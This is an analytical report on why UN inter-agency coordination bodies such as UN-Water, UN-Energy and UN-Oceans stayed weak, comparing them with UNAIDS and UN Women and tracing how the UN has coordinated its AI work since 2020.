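Scholars most often attribute the UN's weakness on energy to national security concerns. Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen argued in *The United Nations and global energy governance* (2010) that governments were reluctant to address energy internationally because it was so closely tied to their security and economic development. The result was almost a "normative and institutional vacuum", with few agreed principles or institutions. Efforts to fill it within the UN during the 2000s met considerable resistance, while initiatives outside the UN multiplied.

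A government that depends on imported gas wants to choose its own suppliers and decide how much to store. It gains little from letting an international body comment on those choices, and a rival might use the information. By this reasoning, UN-Energy could not have become strong however well its members had designed it, because governments did not want the UN to have much of an energy policy to coordinate.

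*The UN and Energy* (Leopoldsson 2014), a paper for the Swedish Institute of International Affairs, examines what governments discussed, using official documents from four UN summits on the environment and development between 1972 and 2012, and from three sessions of the UN Commission on Sustainable Development. It sorts the documents' treatment of energy into security, economic, environmental and social aspects.

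Energy security played a small part. The documents from the 1992 Rio summit do not mention it, and the Commission's 2001 report treats energy resources as plentiful. It became more prominent in 2006 and 2007, after oil prices rose. Importing countries worried about supply, while exporters wanted "energy security" to include stable demand for their oil. The largest change over the whole period was growing attention to social questions, such as poor people's access to electricity.

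Leopoldsson nevertheless suggests that worries about security could explain why governments agreed on so little, while conceding that the official documents don't show it. Governments may have taken the subject elsewhere, for example to NATO. That is plausible, since diplomats rarely announce that they are blocking a proposal to protect their oil supply. But it makes the explanation hard to test, because if both silence about security and open discussion of it count as support, no official document could count against it. Interviews with negotiators or records of their instructions would be much better evidence.

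Luomi (2020), in *The Global Governance of Sustainable Energy*, also describes disagreement about what energy policy was for. Many developing countries cared more about getting electricity than about which technology produced it, fossil fuel producers wanted to protect their economies, and small island states pressed for renewables and lower emissions. When developing countries proposed a UN agency for solar energy in the early 1980s, the United States and Japan were among those that opposed it. Some observers suspected that the two countries wanted to prevent future industrial competition.

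Governments did eventually create such a body outside the UN, the International Renewable Energy Agency, founded in 2009. It had 161 member states by the time Luomi wrote. So states were willing to have an energy agency, provided that it promoted renewables and had no say over oil and gas. The security explanation fits this if it applies only to fossil fuels. It doesn't explain as well why UN-Energy couldn't persuade its own members to attend meetings and coordinate their work on cooking stoves or energy efficiency, since that work didn't threaten any country's oil supply.

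The reluctance has weakened somewhat. In *The Legitimation of Global Energy Governance* (2015), Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen wrote that it was still "almost taboo" to raise the need for international energy norms, but saw the proposed energy goal as a significant step. In *The UN, Energy and the Sustainable Development Goals* (2016), Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen judged the adopted goal the most explicit global norm so far on how the world should produce and consume energy, even though negotiators had kept many elements out of the text.

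### The case for doing without a centre

Luomi argues that the lack of a central authority has also been a strength in sustainable energy, though most of these scholars treat it as a problem. The field is "polycentric", meaning that many separate organisations and partnerships govern parts of it without a clear hierarchy. They include the renewable energy agency, Sustainable Energy for All, the International Energy Agency, the World Bank's energy programme and the Clean Energy Ministerial, a group of governments that the United States brought together in 2010.

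According to Luomi, such partnerships can act quickly because many are informal. They can also specialise, adapt to one country or region, and bring in companies and cities that have no seat in a UN agency. In the Africa Clean Energy Corridor, for example, the renewable energy agency did not need approval from UN-Energy's 20 or so members to help identify promising areas for wind and solar power, assess whether regulations were ready and give technical assistance.

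Sustainable Energy for All is probably Luomi's strongest example. Its three objectives, adopted in 2011, influenced the negotiations on the energy goal, so the campaign may have shaped the goal more than UN-Energy did.

Luomi concedes that without a single organisation or treaty, it is harder to adopt common rules, and nobody can push all countries to do more. Results in 2020 were also far behind the goal, and forecasters expected 620 million people to lack electricity in 2030. Nobody knows whether a central agency would have done better, but the results show that a field can have many energetic partnerships and still fall far behind its targets.

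Luomi quotes Kandeh Yumkella, who led both UN-Energy and Sustainable Energy for All, as thinking that in the long run the UN needed an energy "entity" rather than a decentralised model, because only an entity could sustain support for 15 or 20 years. Yumkella wanted it to include private companies because it would need their money and knowledge.

Supporters of polycentric governance may still want organisations to work together. Cherp, Jewell and Goldthau, in *Governing Global Energy*, argued against analysing energy institutions in isolation, and Leopoldsson draws on their work to argue for stronger links between them. Somebody has to build those links, so UN-Energy's modest work of sharing information and finding partners looks more valuable on this view than it does to someone who expected UN-Energy to steer.

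Work since 2020 has mostly examined whole fields, such as ocean or water governance, and no newer study seems to compare the mechanisms. The disagreement about decentralisation continues in this work. The United Nations' *Global overview of ocean governance*, part of its third World Ocean Assessment, presents polycentric arrangements as a way to overcome fragmentation. In Heriot-Watt University's *Experts urge for stronger global coordination to protect the ocean*, researchers who studied progress on the ocean goal warn that fragmented governance is undermining international efforts. Scholars at a conference session described by the Udall Center, a policy institute at the University of Arizona, called global water governance highly fragmented at the time of the 2023 UN conference, when UN-Water was twenty years old. None of these sources separates the effect of UN-Water or UN-Oceans from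 that of the wider field.

Zelli, Bäckstrand and colleagues (2020), in *Mapping the Climate-Energy Nexus*, help to reconcile the two sides by distinguishing between sharing information and setting standards. Another organisation that shares information usually adds to what the others provide, as long as they are connected. But when another organisation sets standards, it may undermine existing standards, because governments and companies can pick whichever suits them. For example, two agencies that each publish a guide to digging safe wells do little harm. But if one tells a district that its aquifer can support seventy wells and the other says thirty, officials will be tempted to believe the higher figure.

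## Why the mechanisms stayed weak

The inspections and reviews of UN-Water, UN-Energy and UN-Oceans contain no case of an agency dropping or merging one of its own programmes because a mechanism asked it to. Officials, inspectors and scholars have suggested five reasons:

- too little money and staff
- leaders who were too junior
- members that answer to separate boards
- governments and agencies that preferred weak coordination
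- subjects too close to national interests

These explanations call for different remedies. Hiring more staff makes sense if the mechanisms were short of staff, but it would achieve little if their members did not want to be coordinated. Comparing the mechanisms gives a rough test of each explanation. If one mechanism had something the others lacked and still could not steer its members, then lacking it cannot fully explain why the others were weak.

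### More money and staff

If a lack of money was the main problem, a mechanism's influence over its members should grow with its budget. UN-Oceans seems to fit this pattern, since in 2012 it had no budget and had never surveyed its members' projects.

UN-Water is the main evidence against blaming the mechanisms' weakness on a lack of staff and money. Its core staff grew from a couple of advisers in 2009 to seven people in 2018, but Swann and André still found that it lacked the authority to direct its members and relied on their goodwill. Of the 42 people who answered a question about resources, 24 said UN-Water had enough for its current mandate. That mandate didn't include telling an agency to stop a project, so their answers don't show what resources it would need to do that.

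UN-Water also had less money than its budgets suggest. Its core budget for 2016 and 2017 was about $3.7 million, but its income seems to have been less than 60% of that, or roughly $1 million in 2016. Sweden provided 63% of the core funding and Switzerland 32%. One could reasonably argue that UN-Water never had enough money to test whether a lack of it kept the mechanisms weak.

UN-Water's budget paid for a secretariat and could not be used to finance members' projects. Its record therefore suggests that a better secretariat is not enough to steer members, but it doesn't show whether a mechanism that controlled part of their funding could do so.

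### An agency head in the chair

If the leadership explanation is right, members should take part more and concede more once an agency head is in charge. The 2018 reviewers credited UN-Water's senior chair with greater power to bring people together, which supports the prediction about participation.

UN-Energy was also led by an agency head, but most of its members still did not contribute regularly in 2010. Schubert and Gupta report that even in its thematic clusters, the agencies that were not leading gave too little support.

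One difference between the two was staff. UN-Water's chair had a core team, and past chairs had kept a small team or one dedicated person in their own agency. Swann and André thought this had increased the chairs' influence. UN-Energy had no full-time staff. A senior chair can get other agency heads to listen, but someone still has to draft proposals and chase replies. UN-Water's members may also have been keener from the start, since they kept meeting after the agency heads abolished their old committee in 2001.

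Neither chair could make concessions on behalf of another agency, and each ran an organisation that might compete with other members for donors' money. A powerful leader also risks being seen as pursuing personal views or interests, according to the review UN-Energy published in 2010, which cites Bauer's research on treaty secretariats.

The Secretary-General had wanted agency heads to chair all three mechanisms, according to the agency heads' reply to the inspection of UN-Oceans. In 2013, governments chose terms of reference for UN-Oceans that didn't include a standing chair, so nobody knows how much a senior chair would have helped there.

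### Why the inspectors and the scholars disagreed

In 2012, the Joint Inspection Unit's inspectors treated UN-Water and UN-Energy as examples for UN-Oceans to follow. A year later, Schubert and Gupta published ratings of roughly the same arrangements, and neither mechanism received a single plus for its capacity to steer.

The inspectors and Schubert and Gupta mostly used different standards. The inspectors compared UN-Water and UN-Energy with UN-Oceans, and UN-Water was clearly better run than UN-Oceans. Schubert and Gupta asked whether a mechanism could get its members to remove duplication, and they noted that UN-Water's programme managers had no direct authority to remove gaps and overlaps between members' mandates. Both judgements of UN-Water can be right, because a mechanism can be well run without having authority over its members.

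The strongest praise came from the agencies themselves. In their reply, the agency heads referred to the "best practices" of UN-Energy and UN-Water when responding to a recommendation about internal procedures, such as those for membership, meetings and decisions. They did not claim there that either mechanism had reduced overlap.

The inspectors' view of UN-Energy is harder to reconcile with Schubert and Gupta's. The inspectors held it up as an example even though they knew it had inactive members, and its main advantage over UN-Oceans was its chair. Schubert and Gupta's low rating fits the evidence better.

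### UNAIDS, a joint programme with its own board

UNAIDS and UN Women have had far more money than any of the three mechanisms, so they show what more funding can and can't achieve.

ECOSOC established UNAIDS in 1994 to coordinate the UN's response to the HIV epidemic, and it began work in January 1996. Ten UN agencies and the World Bank, known as cosponsors, run their own HIV programmes, and a secretariat under an executive director coordinates them. The governing board has 22 governments as voting members. The cosponsors and five delegates from non-governmental organisations take part but can't vote.

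Like UN-Water, UNAIDS depends on voluntary contributions, but it operates on a much larger scale. Swann and André put its revenue at $228 million in 2015, and by 2019 it had 78 country offices. They write that it began as a coordinating mechanism and soon became a major implementing agency. Their interviewees admired its fundraising and its effect on the epidemic but showed little enthusiasm for turning UN-Water into something similar.

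Cronin and Kamioka reviewed UNAIDS for the Joint Inspection Unit in *Review of the Management and Administration of the Joint United Nations Programme* (2019). They found that shortages of money and staff were among the causes of strained relations between the secretariat and the cosponsors. Donors had cut funding for both, and both had then reduced their HIV staff. The founders of UNAIDS had thought of the cosponsors as "co-owners", but Cronin and Kamioka wanted to reassess how "joint" the programme really was.

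Another suggestion was that each cosponsor decide whether taking part still matched its own mandate. So members could reconsider their place even in a coordinating body with a board and a large budget. The secretariat's staff seemed to hold higher grades than their counterparts in other UN health organisations, which could make cooperation in the field more awkward.

Despite their criticisms, the reviewers thought that other programmes could copy parts of the UNAIDS model, including how it mobilised its cosponsors and worked with them in the field. Their review covered management and administration, and its main findings don't include a count of overlapping programmes before and after UNAIDS began. Neither UNAIDS nor UN-Water has a measure of how much duplication it removed, so the comparison between them rests on what each body could do and how well its members cooperated.

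### The attempt to close UNAIDS

As part of the UN80 reform, the Secretary-General proposed closing UNAIDS by the end of 2026. The UNAIDS board rejected the proposal on 26 October 2026, and UNAIDS (2026) announced the decision the next day. The decision was unanimous, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

UNAIDS will continue as a smaller "hub". *UNAIDS Board Rejects ‘Sunsetting’, Opting Instead For Transformation* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that it had already cut its staff from 608 to 294, with only 19 of them at its Geneva headquarters. The secretariat's 2026 budget is $85.1 million. A board working group recommended that the cosponsors become the "primary implementer" of technical work, while the hub concentrates on advocacy, coordination, data and support for affected communities.

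A team of officials and community representatives still has to prepare the fully costed plan the board asked for. Executive director Winnie Byanyima's term ends in December, so the Secretary-General has to find an interim replacement, and the chair of the board has to report the decision to ECOSOC.

Having its own board probably helped UNAIDS survive. The Secretary-General could propose closing it, but governments could formally refuse through the board. UN-Water has no comparable protection, because the agency heads who confirmed it could presumably end it, as they ended its predecessor in 2001. However, the UNAIDS board couldn't replace the lost money, and UNAIDS survived with less than half its former staff.

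The change also brings UNAIDS a little closer to UN-Water's design, in which a centre coordinates and members carry out the technical work. UNAIDS will still be much larger, with a 2026 budget about 20 times UN-Water's planned annual core budget.

### UN Women, formed by a merger

The General Assembly created UN Women in 2010 by merging two UN Secretariat offices, a research and training institute, and a development fund, all of which worked on women's rights and gender equality. UN Women began work in 2011, and its revenue had reached $334.5 million by 2016, according to Swann and André. Much of that money pays for projects in individual countries, so the figure doesn't measure what the UN spends on coordinating work in this area.

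UN Women has a mandate to coordinate as well as run projects. Its role in each country is to lead the UN team's work on gender equality, under the UN's senior official there. But its founders wanted it to "enhance, not replace" the work of other agencies, such as UNICEF and UNDP, and those agencies kept their own programmes.

Most joint work on gender equality still goes through the Inter-Agency Network on Women and Gender Equality, which UN Women chairs. UN Women's governing board doesn't usually discuss how to coordinate other agencies' programmes. Governments gave UN Women a clear lead, a board and hundreds of millions of dollars, but it still needed a network like UN-Water to coordinate with other agencies.

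The network seems to have improved. Swann and André cite a 2013 evaluation by the Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank, in which partner agencies reported that coordination had improved markedly since UN Women's creation and gave the network's more effective meetings as an example. The evaluation covered only UN Women's work on peace, security and humanitarian response, and this finding relied on partners' opinions. The reviews of UN-Water have the same weakness.

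UN-SWAP, a system-wide gender scheme under which UN bodies report on how well they meet common standards, provides somewhat better evidence. According to UNAIDS's 2024 report under the scheme, the agency heads endorsed a gender equality policy in 2006, but the framework for carrying it out followed only after governments created UN Women. The Chief Executives Board endorsed the framework in April 2012. A 2019 Joint Inspection Unit review found that it had been a catalyst for progress.

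Agencies may have accepted UN-SWAP, a shared standard on gender equality, partly because they could all adopt it without handing work to a competitor. By contrast, two agencies that want to drill wells over the same aquifer may not both be able to go ahead.

### Separate boards

If this explanation is right, even a well-funded and well-led mechanism will be unable to overrule an agency. Steering should become possible only when one body has authority over all the organisations involved.

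The merger that produced UN Women is the best support for this. The four merged bodies all belonged to the central UN, so the General Assembly could reorganise them. It could not have merged FAO's irrigation work into WHO in the same way. The merger also did not result from a network persuading the bodies to combine, so it is stronger evidence for the power of a common superior than for coordination.

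A later example is weaker evidence for the same point. UN Women, UNDP, UNICEF and UNFPA (the UN's population fund) included a common chapter in their strategic plans for 2018 to 2021. All four are closely tied to the General Assembly, and none is a specialized agency. The chapter made it easier to see what each contributed to gender equality, but agencies can agree on a shared text without changing much of their work.

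Separate boards also affect officials' incentives. UN-Energy's reviewers looked at several evaluations of UN coordinating bodies and found a common problem. Each organisation rewarded its staff for its own work, which discouraged joint work. An official who cancels a project so that another agency can do it better helps the UN as a whole, but may have less to report to their own agency.

A 2014 UN-Water study of 13 countries complicates this explanation. The main UN work on water in those countries was usually drinking water and sanitation, mostly led by UNICEF. Coordination was relatively well established in that work, but less so on other water issues. UNICEF and its partners answered to separate boards in both cases, so separate boards do not prevent cooperation, at least where one agency has an accepted lead and the others have little reason to object. One person quoted in the study wanted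 to force agencies to collaborate, but complained that there were "no sanctions" for those that did not.

Separate boards also can't explain why UN-Water did more than UN-Oceans, because the member agencies of both had them. At most, they explain why none of the mechanisms could overrule a member. But the boards consist largely of the same governments, so a government that wanted FAO and WHO to stop competing could send the same instructions to its delegates at both.

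### Governments and agencies that wanted weak coordination

If this explanation is right, governments and agencies should turn down stronger arrangements when offered them. They often did. Some agencies objected to the secretariat proposed for UN-Oceans, and governments declined to pay for it. UN-Energy's members also appear not to have fully adopted any of their three options for growth.

UN-Energy's reviewers found what seemed to be general agreement among members on the need for more coherence, but also "cautiousness" about allowing UN-Energy to reach its full potential. Members weren't sure how much they wanted a framework that required them to collaborate.

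The interviews for UN-Water's 2018 review show a similar reluctance. Members wanted to keep the mechanism's light, agile structure, while outsiders were more likely to want a new system "with more teeth". This is roughly what one would expect if members valued exchanging information but did not want to give up any control.

A mechanism's weakness alone does not show that anybody wanted it to be weak. Members may have asked for more and failed to get it, or may not have thought about it much. Written objections and refusals, such as the reply on UN-Oceans, are the best evidence of what members wanted because they record a choice. UN-Water's members left less of a record, so it is harder to know whether they rejected a stronger body or assumed that nobody would agree to one.

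UNAIDS and UN Women are evidence that governments have no general preference for weak mechanisms. Governments created both, gave them boards and funded them generously for years. UNAIDS's board then defended it against the Secretary-General's proposal. Finland, France, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands and Switzerland supported a new intergovernmental body on water. However, Swann and André doubted that it would have more influence than the existing arrangements, and some interviewees expected resistance to another UN commission.

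So the preference seems to depend on the problem. HIV was a fast-moving epidemic, and Cronin and Kamioka thought the urgency of the 1990s explained why governments accepted an unusual structure so quickly. For women's rights, a long-standing group of UN bodies was ready to merge. Neither condition held for oceans in 2003. But such reasons are easy to find after the fact, and two cases are too few to show which reasons mattered.

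### Subjects close to national interests

If national interests were the main obstacle, UN-Energy should be the weakest mechanism, since energy is closely tied to security and to the income of oil and gas producers. It was weaker than UN-Water. Its 2010 reviewers called it "less evolved", with fewer staff and no dedicated fund.

The sensitivity of the subject explains the weakness of UN-Oceans less well. UN-Oceans was weaker than UN-Energy in 2012, even though governments had agreed on a detailed law of the sea. Governments do have strong interests in fishing, shipping and minerals at sea, and they also quarrel over shared rivers. But if every subject counts as sensitive, sensitivity doesn't distinguish energy from oceans or water.

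HIV also counts against this explanation. It involves sex work, drug use and homosexuality, on which governments disagree sharply, yet it led to a much stronger body than water did. Perhaps powerful states care less about disagreements over values than about control of their fuel supplies. That narrower explanation would be more plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it, because the HIV epidemic also brought urgency and donor money.

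National interests may still have contributed indirectly to the inactivity of UN-Energy's members. Governments' general wariness of energy could have left UN-Energy without the money that would have made joint work attractive. In that case, both national interests and the lack of resources would help explain the inactivity.

### Was light coordination the point?

Defenders of the mechanisms can reply that these criticisms judge them by the wrong standard. UN-Water and UN-Oceans were set up to support their members' programmes, not to control them. On this view, a mechanism has done its job if it helps agencies exchange information and plan a few joint projects at low cost.

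Coordination can cost little compared with what the agencies spend. UN-Water would cover its planned core budget for a year by helping to avoid duplication worth about 1.5% of the $280 million that one drought programme was seeking in early 2026. A stronger body would have to achieve much more to be worth its cost, and some people who work in the field think a new layer of coordination would mainly waste their time.

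UN-Water's budget leaves out most of what members spend on taking part. According to Swann and André, a 2015 survey of almost half of UN-Water's members put their average in-kind contribution at $1.9 million, of which 63% was staff time and 17% was travel. Their summary doesn't make clear whether this is the average per member or per year. Either way, it is more than the roughly $1 million that UN-Water's core budget received in 2016. Some members struggled to justify the time and travel. Light coordination may therefore be expensive for the agencies even though it costs the trust fund's donors little.

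The benefits are also unknown. Nobody has measured how much duplication UN-Water prevented, so the 1.5% is only a threshold that it would have to reach. UN-Water may well pass it, since one good conversation could stop two agencies from paying for the same survey. UN-Oceans and UN-Energy have smaller budgets and would need to prevent even less, but low thresholds don't show that any of the three prevented enough.

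The mechanisms promised to do more than share information. Swann and André list reducing duplication by UN bodies among UN-Water's main objectives, and UN-Energy was supposed to keep an overview of its members' planned work and strengthen the links between their programmes. It would be unfair to criticise the mechanisms for failing to steer if they had promised only to share information. Since they also promised to reduce duplication, governments can fairly ask whether there is less of it.

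The defence that the mechanisms were intentionally weak is most convincing for tasks on which members already agree, such as shared statistics, common advice to governments and World Water Day, and is unconvincing for conflicts between programmes. It is also consistent with the explanation that governments and agencies preferred weak coordination. The added claim is that they were right to prefer it.

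### What the comparison can separate

The table compares the cases on money, leadership and what members did. UN-Water appears twice because it changed so much between its reviews.

| Case | Money and staff | Leadership | Participation and coordination | Programmes merged or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN-Oceans, 2012 | No budget or dedicated staff | Part-time coordinator | Patchy | No case in the inspection |
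| UN-Energy, 2010 | No fund or full-time staff | Agency head | Fewer than half of members regularly active | No case in the review |
| UN-Water, 2009 | Trust fund, two advisers | Elected chair | Better communication at headquarters | No case in the review |
| UN-Water, 2018 | Trust fund, seven staff | Agency head | More visible globally, weak in countries | No case in the review |
| UNAIDS, 2019 | Large budget, 78 country offices | Full-time executive director | Strained relations with cosponsors | No case in the main findings |
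| UN Women, 2010s | Large budget | Full-time head | Partners reported better coordination | General Assembly merged four bodies to create it |

Money and senior leadership are not enough for a coordinating body to steer its member agencies. UN-Water gained both and still had no power over overlapping mandates. UNAIDS had much more of both, but its cosponsors could still reconsider whether to take part. Money and leadership are still useful, as UN-Oceans, which lacked both, found it hard even to hold a proper meeting.

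The evidence is weaker on whether dedicated staff or a senior chair matters more. UN-Water in 2009, with two advisers and no agency head as chair, seems to have done better than UN-Energy in 2010, which had an agency head as chair but no full-time staff. This suggests that a few dedicated staff do more for routine cooperation than a senior chair. But water agencies had cooperated for longer, and UN-Water's staff and leadership both changed before the 2018 review, so this is only weak evidence.

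National interests probably matter for energy, but they don't explain all three cases. Energy also differed from water in its history, its funding and the number of agencies already working together. No two cases differ in only one of these ways, so the effects are hard to separate.

Separate boards and governments' preference for weak coordination are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because both predict what happened at UN-Water, UN-Energy and UN-Oceans. Governments sit on the agencies' boards and also approve or accept the mechanisms' weak terms. They may leave overlaps between agencies alone because separate boards make it hard to remove them, or they may keep the boards separate because they don't want the UN system to act as one organisation.

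The 2024 water strategy could help to show whether coordination stayed weak because the agencies have separate boards or because governments accepted the weakness, since governments themselves asked for the strategy through the General Assembly. If they then used each agency's board to instruct FAO, WHO and UNICEF to change programmes that conflicted with the strategy, and the boards still made incompatible decisions, the boards' separation would look like the real obstacle. If governments never gave those instructions, they probably wanted a common strategy but were content for the agencies to ignore it.

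## How the UN has coordinated its AI work since 2020

The High-level Committee on Programmes (HLCP) and the agency heads had been discussing artificial intelligence since 2017. In October 2020, HLCP created the UN Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (IAWG-AI), led jointly by ITU and UNESCO, to coordinate the UN's work on AI. The decision again left the agencies' boards and budgets unchanged. UN-Water, UN-Energy and UN-Oceans were information items at the same online session, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of 40th Session* (2020).

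### Two lead agencies and four tasks

ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, and UNESCO, which was working on the ethics of AI, both had a good claim to lead on AI. An older version of the UN Chief Executives Board's *Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* page describes their pairing as a combination of the UN's "ethical and technological pillars".

HLCP approved the group's terms of reference in March 2021. The UN Chief Executives Board's *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (2020-2025)* page lists four tasks:

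- exchange information within the UN system
- strengthen the system's own capacity
- complement and contribute to existing efforts
- help agencies cooperate when they build up governments' capacity

These tasks cover exchanging information and some joint planning, but not steering. If two agencies were each building an AI tool to advise the same farmers, the group could point this out and suggest that they work together, but it could not make either of them stop.

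The co-chairs were senior officials but not agency heads. They included Tomas Lamanauskas, ITU's deputy secretary-general, and Gabriela Ramos, an assistant director-general at UNESCO. Only agency heads belong to the Chief Executives Board (CEB), so neither could raise AI there the way UN-Water's chair can raise water, though both could ask their own agency head to do it.

Membership grew quickly, although ITU's figures vary. ITU (2025) counted almost 50 UN entities in a November 2025 paper. A month later, ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025) put the figure at over 50, while ITU's *Collaboration with the United Nations System* (2026) put it at over 40. All three figures are higher than UN-Water's 36 UN members.

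### Principles, a white paper and a list of projects

The group's first main product was a set of ten principles for the ethical use of AI within the UN system. It wrote them in 2022, after UNESCO's member states had adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI, and the CEB endorsed them that September. In January 2024 the CEB's management committee assigned an AI task force to write a framework for the use of AI in UN organisations. The task force's terms of reference (UN Chief Executives Board, 2024) required the framework to follow the principles.

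UN bodies report regularly on how well they meet UN-SWAP, the shared gender standard, but the CEB describes no similar reporting for the AI principles. It is hard to know how many agencies have changed what they do because of the principles.

In 2023 the group began a white paper on AI governance. The paper examined the UN's existing institutions, their functions and the international norms that might apply to AI. HLCP approved it in March 2024, the CEB endorsed it, and the UN system offered it to the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, among others. The paper is much like the technical advice that UN-Water gave on the water goal, and its influence is just as hard to trace.

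In October 2024, HLCP extended the group for 12 months and asked it for a small number of practical outputs. According to ITU, the new work plan included an AI toolbox and a shared online platform that would classify projects in a standard way. The main result was the UN AI Resource Hub, a searchable public list of more than 700 AI initiatives from over 50 UN entities.

The hub draws on a report that ITU compiles each year from information supplied by UN organisations. In the edition published in 2025, 53 entities reported 729 projects for 2024, about 80% more than the 406 reported for 2023. Some of the increase probably reflects real growth in the use of AI, but entities may also have become better at reporting, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

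The AI group did much better than UN-Oceans, which had no such list in 2012. The hub is also more useful than UN-Water's inventory of which organisation works on which target, because it lists individual initiatives. An official planning an AI tool for farmers could search it for similar projects before spending money. But the hub can only help avoid duplication if somebody searches it and one of the agencies is then willing to change its plans.

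In October 2025, HLCP's members praised the hub, which had not yet launched, as a practical tool. The published record of that discussion contains no case of an agency merging or dropping an AI project because of the group, which had been meeting for more than four years.

### How the group outlived its mandate

In spring 2025, the chair of the High-level Committee on Programmes (HLCP) told members that the group's mandate would end that October. The instruction came from the Secretary-General, who chairs the UN Chief Executives Board (CEB). According to the CEB's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its fiftieth session* (2025), the reason was that HLCP's subsidiary bodies are temporary and exist for coordination within the UN system.

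At HLCP's meeting in Vienna on 2 and 3 October, Lamanauskas and Max Kendrick, UNESCO's AI coordinator, presented the group's final report, which their two agencies had written. They proposed that the group continue as a stand-alone mechanism outside HLCP, with updated governance arrangements and new terms of reference. The proposal "found strong support", and many members wanted to help set up the mechanism.

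HLCP formally decided only to take note of the final report and end the group's mandate under the committee. It did not create a successor, approve terms for one, or assign it staff or money. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination likewise wrote in its annual report to ECOSOC that members had "expressed support" for the change.

By 10 December 2025, ITU was reporting that the group had become a "stable institutional coordination mechanism". No founding decision appears to have been published apart from HLCP's discussion, so the successor seems to be based on an understanding among ITU, UNESCO and the members who wanted to continue.

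Only the group's mandate clearly changed. The group has kept its name, as ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI* page shows. ITU and UNESCO still co-chair it. They also provide its secretariat, and ITU describes them as "continuing" in that role. Neither agency appears to have published the group's budget, its staff numbers or the new terms of reference that the co-chairs promised to discuss with members.

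The AI group began as an HLCP body and has since become an arrangement among its members, whereas HLCP confirmed UN-Water after its members had set it up informally.

At its Vienna meeting, HLCP took note of progress reports on UN-Water, UN-Energy and UN-Oceans, which have all been running for about twenty years, but it did not keep its five-year-old group on AI because HLCP's own bodies were supposed to be temporary. It handled organised crime similarly. A temporary team had written a common approach, and HLCP took note of a plan for the UN Office on Drugs and Crime to lead a new mechanism outside the committee. HLCP now seems to prefer to help agencies agree on a common position and then leave the longer work to whichever of them will run it.

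Leaving HLCP has an advantage for the AI group, because a body meant for internal coordination is poorly suited to supporting negotiations among governments. The co-chairs told HLCP that the new arrangements would serve governments' requests better. But the group no longer has a committee above it. UN-Water can take a question to the agency heads through HLCP, while the AI group has no published way to do so.

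### Support "within existing resources and mandates"

Five weeks before the Vienna meeting, governments had given the group a new task. In resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both needed staff to organise meetings, consult governments and prepare documents. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) asked the Secretary-General to arrange this support "within existing resources and mandates", drawing on capacities across the UN system, "including those of the Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence".

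When the Assembly asks for something within existing resources, it provides no extra money from the regular budget. Officials have to do the new work alongside their other duties, or drop something else. The word "mandates" means that agencies also gain no new powers.

The Secretary-General could only ask ITU and UNESCO for staff, but both were already leading the AI group and had good reasons to accept. An agency that did not want the work could presumably have declined. The Assembly used even softer language for other UN bodies, encouraging them to take the panel and the Dialogue into account "within their respective mandates and resources".

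In June 2025 a delegation told the Committee for Programme and Coordination, which reviews the CEB's annual report, that nobody should impose system-wide approaches on UN organisations without the consent of their governing bodies (United Nations, 2025). The remark was about coordination in general, so it applies to AI as well as water.

The Assembly also encouraged governments, companies, foundations and other donors to contribute voluntarily, partly to pay for travel by people from developing countries. Donors' contributions must be public. Disclosure matters more for AI than it did for UN-Water, whose main donors were governments, because an AI company could help pay for discussions about how governments should regulate it.

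Existing resources have meanwhile been shrinking. The UN system's workforce fell by roughly 12% between 2024 and 2025, according to *51st Session of the High Level Committee on Management*, an account by FICSA, a federation of UN staff associations. In an HLCP survey, 74% of responding organisations expected changes to their programmes in 2026, up from 63% in 2025. Some reported concentrating on their core mandates and cutting back work that crosses several fields, which includes AI coordination for nearly every member except ITU and UNESCO.

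### Who ran the Global Dialogue

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. ITU and UNESCO coordinated its joint secretariat, which also included the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) and the Secretary-General's executive office. ITU told its governing council that the same four bodies support the scientific panel, but with ODET as coordinator.

The Assembly asked for the capacities of a group with around 50 members, but two of them, ITU and UNESCO, did most of the coordinating. The others can contribute through the group's meetings, but they have no seat in the joint secretariat. This is probably sensible, since a secretariat of 50 organisations would be hard to run. But it makes the Dialogue better evidence of what ITU and UNESCO can organise than of how well the whole UN system coordinates.

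The secretariat's job was to support the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, by arranging consultations and helping to prepare the programme. Consultations began in January 2026 and brought in more than 1,500 written submissions, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Governments ranked help with building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

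More than 3,000 people attended the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. These figures come from *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, by CADE, a project that works with civil society on digital policy. This was a considerable achievement for a secretariat that had no budget of its own and was assembled in under a year. By comparison, UN-Oceans had found it hard to gather its own members for a meeting in 2012.

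The Assembly had made the job easier by scheduling the Dialogue in the same city and week as ITU's annual AI for Good summit, which many delegates and exhibitors would have attended anyway. UN-Oceans also had to hold its meetings alongside other events, but for the Dialogue, ITU had a large conference organisation ready to use.

There seems to be no published figure for the joint secretariat's cost or staff numbers. Its future is also unsettled. ITU described its coordinating role with UNESCO as one for the first session of the Dialogue, and the second is due in New York in May 2027. The Assembly may decide whether to continue both the panel and the Dialogue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, its 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, in the session that opens in September 2027. Over 500 of the submissions asked for the process to continue.

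### AI in the agencies' own offices

The IAWG-AI mainly deals with AI policy and projects that help governments. UN organisations also use AI themselves, to draft reports, automate routine work and support decisions. The CEB's management committee handles this internal use through its Digital and Technology Network, which brings together the organisations' chief information officers. Nearly 100 people attended the network's meeting in Valencia in May 2026.

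Boston Consulting Group presented a survey of 23 UN organisations there. The organisations were quickly increasing their spending on AI, but many lacked mature rules for its use, clear lines of responsibility and staff with the right skills. Many also had no reliable way to tell whether an AI system was worth its cost. According to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Session Report* (2026), the consultants concluded that these gaps held organisations back more than the technology did.

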